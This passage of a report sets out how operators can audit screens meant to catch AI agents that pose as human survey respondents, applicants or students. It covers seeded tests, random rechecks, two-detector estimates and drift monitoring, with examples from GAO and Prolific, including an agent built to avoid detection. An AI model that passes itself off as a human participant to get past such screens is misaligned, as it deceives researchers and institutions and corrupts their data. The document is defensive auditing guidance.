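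Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) quotes Westwood as saying, "We can no longer trust that survey responses are coming from real people." His experiments did not measure how many agents were taking surveys, so on their own they cannot support so broad a statement.

A screen that catches few agents gives its operator little warning when more arrive, so a low flag rate is weak evidence that nobody is attacking it. Suppose the false-positive rate is 1% and the share of agents among participants rises from 1% to 20%. If the screen catches 80% of agents, its flag rate rises from 1.8% to 16.8%, which would be hard to miss. If it catches only 5%, the flag rate rises from 1.0% to 1.8%. In a sample of 1,000, that is a change from about 10 flags to 18, which could easily pass for ordinary fluctuation.

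Evidence of low prevalence therefore has to come from elsewhere. Survey researchers have some from chat histories and in-person comparisons, but most websites, universities and employers have nothing comparable. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* reports that nobody has independently tested the survey platforms' own countermeasures against determined opponents.

Low prevalence may also depend on the behaviour of a few people. When Sehgal and colleagues left out the 21 heaviest users of AI among their 408 participants, the share of assisted submissions fell from 1.00% to 0.40%. A small number of people could therefore change the figure considerably, though this is not evidence that it will rise.

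Low prevalence is also less reassuring when one missed case can do a lot of harm. A club that polls its members about the date of a dinner can reasonably keep a weak screen, but an employer that gives new staff access to sensitive systems needs a stronger one, because a single impostor may cause serious damage.

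## How to test whether a screen still works

An operator who wants to know how many AI agents get past a screen has to look for them, because in most cases nobody will report one. The six-step audit below suits operators who test their own screens, or a supplier's screen with the supplier's permission.

### Step 1: Write down what would reveal a miss

The operator first writes down what the screen measures, which human limit it relies on, and what would reveal that it had wrongly accepted a case. For an attention check, nothing would reveal this, so the operator can't rely on complaints to find out that the check has failed.

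The notes should also define which cases are unacceptable. A survey researcher may not mind if someone uses a chatbot to translate a question, and a university may allow AI in one module and ban it in another. Without a definition, two auditors can examine the same 50 entries and report different miss rates.

### Step 2: Run a seeded test

In a seeded test, the operator puts cases of known origin through the screen and counts how many it catches. The cases should include several current, publicly available AI agents, since most participants could get these. At least one should be an agent that nobody used while developing or adjusting the screen.

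The seeded entries should be mixed in with ordinary ones and go through the whole process, including any human review. Reviewers should not know which entries are seeded, as in the Twente proctoring trial. One person outside the review team should keep a list of the seeded entries and remove them afterwards so they don't contaminate the real data.

Runs that fail for technical reasons need to be counted separately, because the screen has not caught an agent that crashes halfway through a questionnaire. Suppose an operator makes 50 runs, 10 of them crash, and the screen flags 30 of the other 40. The detection rate is 75%, but counting the crashes as catches would raise it to 80%.

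#### Separate results for bots, assisted people and agents

An overall detection rate depends on the mix of cases the operator chose to test. Suppose a screen catches every scripted bot, 20% of AI-assisted people and 10% of agents. A test with 80 bots, 10 assisted people and 10 agents gives an overall rate of 83%. With 10 bots, 10 assisted people and 80 agents, the overall rate falls to 20%.

Wang and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT, one of the text detectors they tested, had an AUROC of 0.87 on answers that a model wrote from the question alone, but no more than 0.55 on surveys that an agent completed. A researcher who tested it only on the first kind of answer would have overestimated how well it detects agents.

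AI-assisted people are the hardest group to seed, because the operator needs volunteers who will use a chatbot for some of their answers and say which ones. This is worth the effort for surveys, where assisted people seem to outnumber agents.

#### What a perfect result can establish

If a screen misses a share p of entries, the chance that it catches all of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, by the usual 95% standard. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to

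upper bound on the miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that finding no cases does not show that a drug is harmless. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Runs without a miss | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
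|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 25 | 12% | 11% |
| 125 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Prolific's detector caught all 125 agent runs in the company's own test, so the upper bound on its miss rate is 2.4%. For any one of the five agents, with only 25 runs, the bound is about 12%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule to subgroups of patients in the same way.

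Even the 2.4% assumes that the agents on a panel resemble the five in the test. Repeated runs of the same agent add little information, so a stricter analysis treats each agent as a single observation. Even if the five were selected at random, catching all of them is compatible with a detector that misses up to 45% of the agents in circulation. Testing 20 agents six times each would be more informative than testing five agents 25 times each. If the detector caught all 20, the upper bound would drop to 14%.

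Gordon says that Prolific's engineers designed one of the five agents to avoid detection. Including such an agent is good practice, but Prolific also made the detector, so an agent from an outside team would have been a more convincing test.

A seeded test can also help an operator choose a threshold. In Gordon's test, reCAPTCHA gave people an average score of 0.98 and agents an average of 0.69, which is enough to pass the default threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 caught 96% of the agents but wrongly flagged 7% of the people. An operator who picks the best threshold for one set of runs should check it on another, because the first set will make it look better than it is.

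#### The GAO's covert applications

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly run seeded tests on the federal health insurance marketplace. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs this marketplace, where Americans buy insurance and claim a subsidy. For GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), investigators invented 20 applicants, some with Social Security numbers that the government had never issued.

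| Insurance year | Applications | Approved | Later status | Subsidies paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | Covered to the end of the year | About $2,350 a month |
| 2025 | 20 | 19 | 18 still active in September 2025 | Over $10,000 a month |

GAO did not complete the remaining application for 2025 because an insurance broker stopped responding. The marketplace approved every application that GAO completed, but later cancelled one person's cover for lack of proof of citizenship. GAO had obtained similar results for 2014 to 2016.

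The test also showed where the screen was weak. In 2024, two of the invented applicants faced automated identity questions and failed them, as GAO had expected, but both got through later when the marketplace handled the failed checks as exceptions. Testing only the automated questions would have missed this weakness. In another case, the marketplace confirmed an applicant's income based on documents that GAO had never sent.

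GAO warns that its results do not generalise to all enrolments. They show that a false applicant can get through but don't measure how many do. GAO also searched the marketplace's records for real misuse. One Social Security number was used to get subsidised cover under more than 125 policies in 2023. Over 58,000 of the numbers used to get a subsidy that year matched death records, although in about 32,000 of these cases the recorded death came after enrolment. Some of the other matches may be typing errors.

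People ran GAO's invented applicants, so the results are not evidence about AI agents. The method would work just as well for them.

#### Testing standards for face checks

Companies that sell remote identity checks can have a laboratory test their products against a published standard. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks (fakes shown to the camera), and the European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers injection attacks (fakes fed into the data). ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* describes ISO/IEC 30107-3 as the long-standing benchmark. It also quotes Akif Khan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying that the lack of a standard for injection attacks had made products hard to compare.

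The specification is still provisional. CEN, the European standards body, approved *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) in October 2024 for an initial three years and planned to ask its members after two years whether it should become a full European Standard. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), describes how to create a test plan. It includes tests with legitimate users, which should expose a product that stops fakes by rejecting nearly everyone. It excludes fakes that a system rejects for poor quality. It also leaves the testing of presentation attacks to the ISO/IEC standard, so a bank needs results for both kinds of attack.

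A buyer also needs to know the pass mark. Khan called for sensible targets and thresholds. Without them, two products could both have been tested under the specification and still offer very different protection.

NHI Mgmt Group's *CEN/TS 18099 exposes the biometric injection validation gap* reports on a 40-day evaluation of a product from the face-check vendor iProov. Skilled testers at the laboratory Ingenium looked for any way in and could not establish a successful injection method. This is good evidence for the product, but it gives no miss rate because the testers were not counting misses over repeated runs, so the rule of three does not apply.

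The report of this result draws on iProov's own blog post. According to InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* (2025), iProov has also urged organisations to prefer vendors tested against the European specification, which is sensible advice, though it also benefits iProov.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* proposes an international version so that laboratories everywhere can use the same method. The working draft has chapters on evaluation, metrics and how to rate attacks.

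### Step 3: Recheck a random sample of accepted cases

A seeded test measures how the screen handles the operator's own agents. To find out what the screen accepts in practice, the operator has to check a random sample of accepted cases with a stronger method.

| Screen | Possible recheck | Honest people it may fail or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks in a survey | A short live conversation about the answers | People who are busy, shy or have forgotten what they wrote |
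| Unsupervised coursework | A conversation about the work, or a supervised exam on the same material | Students who freeze under questioning |
| A bank's identity check | Confirmation from the authority that issued the document, or a branch visit | People with outdated records or no branch nearby |
| A video interview for a remote job | A meeting in person | People who cannot travel |

Suppose a screen accepts 9,600 of 10,000 entries. The operator rechecks 200 of the accepted entries and finds six bad ones, or 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 6.4%. That rate would mean about 288 of the accepted entries are bad, though the number could be from about 106 to 614.

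If the operator also confirms that 300 of the 400 flagged entries were bad, the screen's detection rate is

300 ÷ (300 + 288) ≈ 51%

The uncertainty in the recheck alone means that the true rate could be between about 33% and 74%.

Medical researchers review random samples of patient records to measure how often hospitals harm patients. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* quotes a Swedish study that planned to review 2,000 admissions, enough to estimate a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point. Another study sampled only ten children's admissions per quarter from each of 16 hospitals. This produced 3,840 records over six years, which the researchers expected would give them an 80% chance of detecting a 25% drop in the rate of harm. A university could also spread its rechecks over several terms.

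#### People who do not turn up

The Swedish researchers drew extra records because they expected 10% to be missing or incomplete. That keeps a sample large enough, but it does not help if the bad cases are the ones that go missing.

Suppose a survey company invites 200 respondents to a short video call. Only 150 attend, and three of them cannot explain answers they supposedly gave. That is 2% of those who attended, but if all 50 absentees were agents too, the figure would be 26.5% of the full sample. Most absentees were probably just busy, so the company should report both figures and try to reach the absentees another way.

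### Step 4: Compare two detectors

When a stronger check is unavailable or too expensive, two imperfect detectors can give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to 1896, when Petersen used it to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord.

Suppose detector A flags 60 survey responses and detector B flags 50, with 20 in common. Detector A caught 20 of detector B's 50, or 40%. If A catches 40% of all bad cases, its 60 flags imply a total of 150. In general,

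total cases ≈ (A's flags × B's flags) ÷ flags in common

The detectors flagged 90 different responses between them, so about 60 more got past both. By the same reasoning, detector B's detection rate is 20 out of 60, or 33%.

*Hepatitis A surveillance*, which used the method to count infections recorded in two sources, gives a correction for small samples and a formula for the uncertainty. In this example, the correction gives an estimate of 147 cases, and the formula gives a 95% interval of about 109 to 186.

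The method can give impossible results when the numbers are small. If one detector flags 12 cases and the other flags 10, with four in common, the same formulas give an interval of about 14 to 41 cases. The lower end is impossible because the detectors have already flagged 18 different cases. Webster and Kemp find that the usual small-sample correction often underestimates the total, especially when the detectors have few cases in common.

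The operator has to record which cases each detector flagged, because the two monthly totals are not enough. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), a study of quality control, lists three required counts: the defects that only the first inspector found, those that only the second found, and those that both found.

#### Agents that both detectors miss

The formula assumes that every case is equally easy to catch and that the detectors make their mistakes independently. Suppose a survey contains 100 clumsy agents and 200 capable ones, and each detector catches 80% of the clumsy agents and 10% of the capable ones. Each detector flags 100 agents, and they have 66 in common. The formula gives about 152, roughly half the true total of 300.

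*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes a similar problem with disease records. The hospital doctors who enter a diagnosis in one database are often also responsible for reporting it to the others, so a case missing from one is more likely to be missing from the others too. The review recommends using at least three sources, but found only one study that had done so.

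An operator who can use only two detectors should choose two that rely on different evidence. In a survey, one might examine the device and the other the written answers. An agent that escapes one is then less likely to escape the other for the same reason, though a very capable agent may still escape both.

#### Honest people among the flags

False flags, by contrast, usually make the estimate too high. If ten of the people each detector flagged in the first example were honest, and the two groups of ten did not overlap, removing them would leave 50 and 40 flags with 20 in common. The estimate would fall from 150 to 100.

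This problem appears in real data from *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026). The team re-examined four of its own surveys, all with participants from Prolific. Two researchers read the answers for signs of AI, such as nearly identical stories from different people. The team then ran the same answers through a commercial AI-writing detector.

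In the survey of software developers, the researchers suspected nine of the 128 respondents, and the detector gave 16 some probability of AI use. Six respondents were on both lists, so the formula gives an estimate of 24 cases. But the researchers thought the other ten on the detector's list were honest. If the researchers were right, the estimate falls to nine.

Both methods also used the same text, so they may have missed the same cases. About half of the answers in the four surveys were too short for the detector to score, so the researchers' judgement is the only evidence for those.

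### Step 5: Watch for drift

Between tests, the operator can watch pass rates, scores and completion times for gradual changes. A rise in quality matters as much as a fall, because agents pass some checks more often than people do. The operator should keep a few questions and thresholds fixed, since changing them can also change the figures. Some measures are hard to compare over time. Gordon notes, for example, that mouse-tracking thresholds probably need adjusting for each survey.

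Chance can also cause drift. If 7% of 1,000 respondents fail an attention check one month and 5% of 1,000 fail it the next, the difference is about as large as chance could reasonably produce. Several months of the same trend would be more convincing. The operator should also check distributions as well as averages, because a cluster of nearly identical completion times can appear without changing the mean.

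Drift is a reason to retest the screen, but it does not prove that AI agents are taking part. A new source of participants, a redesigned page or higher pay can also change who participates and how they behave.

CMS's experience shows how easily an operator can misread such figures. CMS noticed that some brokers' accounts were making 600 to 1,000 searches for people in a day, which suggested that several people were sharing a login. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) reports that login sessions fell sharply after CMS tightened its login rules in March 2024, and that CMS took this as a sign that sharing had declined. It may well have, but complaints linked to confirmed unauthorised enrolments and plan changes rose more than fourfold from 2023 to 2025, so the drop in sessions did not mean that consumers were safer.

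### Step 6: Repeat the test and act on the result

A test result applies only to the agents and the version of the screen that were tested. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting the state of online sampling even a couple of months ahead. Operators should therefore repeat the seeded test when an important new model or agent appears and when a supplier updates the screen. Each round should include some agents from the previous round. If the detection rate is lower only for the new agents, they are probably harder to catch, but if it has also fallen for the old ones, something has probably gone wrong with the screen.

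Finding a weakness does not ensure that anyone fixes it. In its 2018 fraud risk assessment, CMS identified the theft of consumers' personal information by brokers and insurance salespeople as the greatest fraud risk to its marketplace. CMS had not completed a newer assessment when GAO reviewed its controls for the 2026 report and found that they did not protect consumers from unauthorised changes. CMS's parent department accepted GAO's two recommendations, but CMS had not yet decided on new controls.

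It helps to decide what each result will lead to before anyone knows the result. A simple set of rules might be:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The screen misses some agents for a reason the operator can fix | Repair it and test it again with new runs |
| The screen catches some agents but accepts too many | Add a second screen that uses different evidence |
| The screen flags agents no more often than honest people | Retire it as a defence against agents, and keep it only if it still catches careless or dishonest people |
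| The result is too uncertain to decide | Recheck more cases by a fixed date |

The operator should set a limit on the share of accepted cases that are bad, based on how much harm one missed case can do. Suppose the operator will add a second screen if that share exceeds 5%. Finding six bad cases in 200, or 3%, doesn't rule this out, because the confidence interval extends to 6.4%. If the operator rechecks another 400 accepted cases and finds the same rate, the interval narrows to about 1.8% to 4.7%, and the screen can stay as it is.

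Adding a screen can also turn away more honest people. Suppose two screens each catch 60% of agents and wrongly flag 2% and 3% of honest people, respectively. If their errors are independent, rejecting everyone flagged by either screen catches 84% of agents but turns away about 5% of honest people. Rejecting only those flagged by both turns away almost no honest people but catches only 36% of agents. A reasonable compromise is to reject the cases that both screens flag and have a person review those that only one flags.

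### Consent and the treatment of honest people

GAO follows published standards for its audits and investigations. Most operators have no such rules for testing a screen, so they should first get written approval from someone with authority over the screen, and agreement from any panel company or supplier whose system the test will touch. A university can use test accounts instead of real students' accounts. Reviewers can be told that such tests take place, as long as they don't learn which entries are seeded.

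When participants sign up, the operator should tell them that a few will face a second check. The operator should pay those few for the extra time and should not treat refusal as proof of cheating. De Souza Santos and colleagues pasted participants' answers into an outside company's detector. An operator who plans to do the same should disclose this in the consent form.

Every seeded test also needs cases from people known to be honest, including those the screen is most likely to misjudge. If only ten of 125 people in a test use a screen reader and the screen flags none of them, its false-positive rate for screen-reader users could still be as high as 26%.

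Removing suspicious responses can change the makeup of a sample. When de Souza Santos and colleagues removed the responses they suspected from a survey about student cheating, the share of Black participants fell from 29.7% to 23.3%. These percentages imply that the team removed about 37% of Black participants (16 of 43) but only 13% of the others (13 of 102). Black participants may have used AI more often, or the reviewers may have been quicker to suspect their writing. Nobody can tell which without answers from both groups that are known to be human. An operator who sees such a gap should investigate it before excluding anyone.

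### Outside access to closed detectors

An operator that tests its own screen may be tempted to choose agents that are easy to catch, or to stop once the result looks good. GAO has less reason to do either, because it reports to Congress, not CMS. In a presentation to the market research industry, DeLuca (2026) calls for stress tests that companies run openly and outsiders judge.

Closed detectors are hard to test. Westwood objects that nobody outside Prolific can verify its claims. He told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to work on Gordon's study. CloudResearch's near-perfect figures also come from the company's own testing. More runs would narrow the statistical uncertainty in such results but would not show whether the company had chosen a fair set of agents and people.

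Outsiders can test a detector without its code or unlimited access to it. Companies have a good reason to keep some secrecy, since cheats could practise against a detector that anyone can use. An independent team could send its own agents and verified people through a live survey without telling the company which were which, then reveal the list after the company had handed over its detector's verdicts. CloudResearch's planned competition with researchers from MIT could work this way, and Ingenium's evaluation of iProov shows that a laboratory can test a closed commercial product.

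Westwood's objection to the existing evidence is therefore sound, but Prolific could answer it without making its detector public. For the answer to be convincing, the independent team would have to choose the agents and publish every result, including those for any agents it dropped, without needing Prolific's approval.
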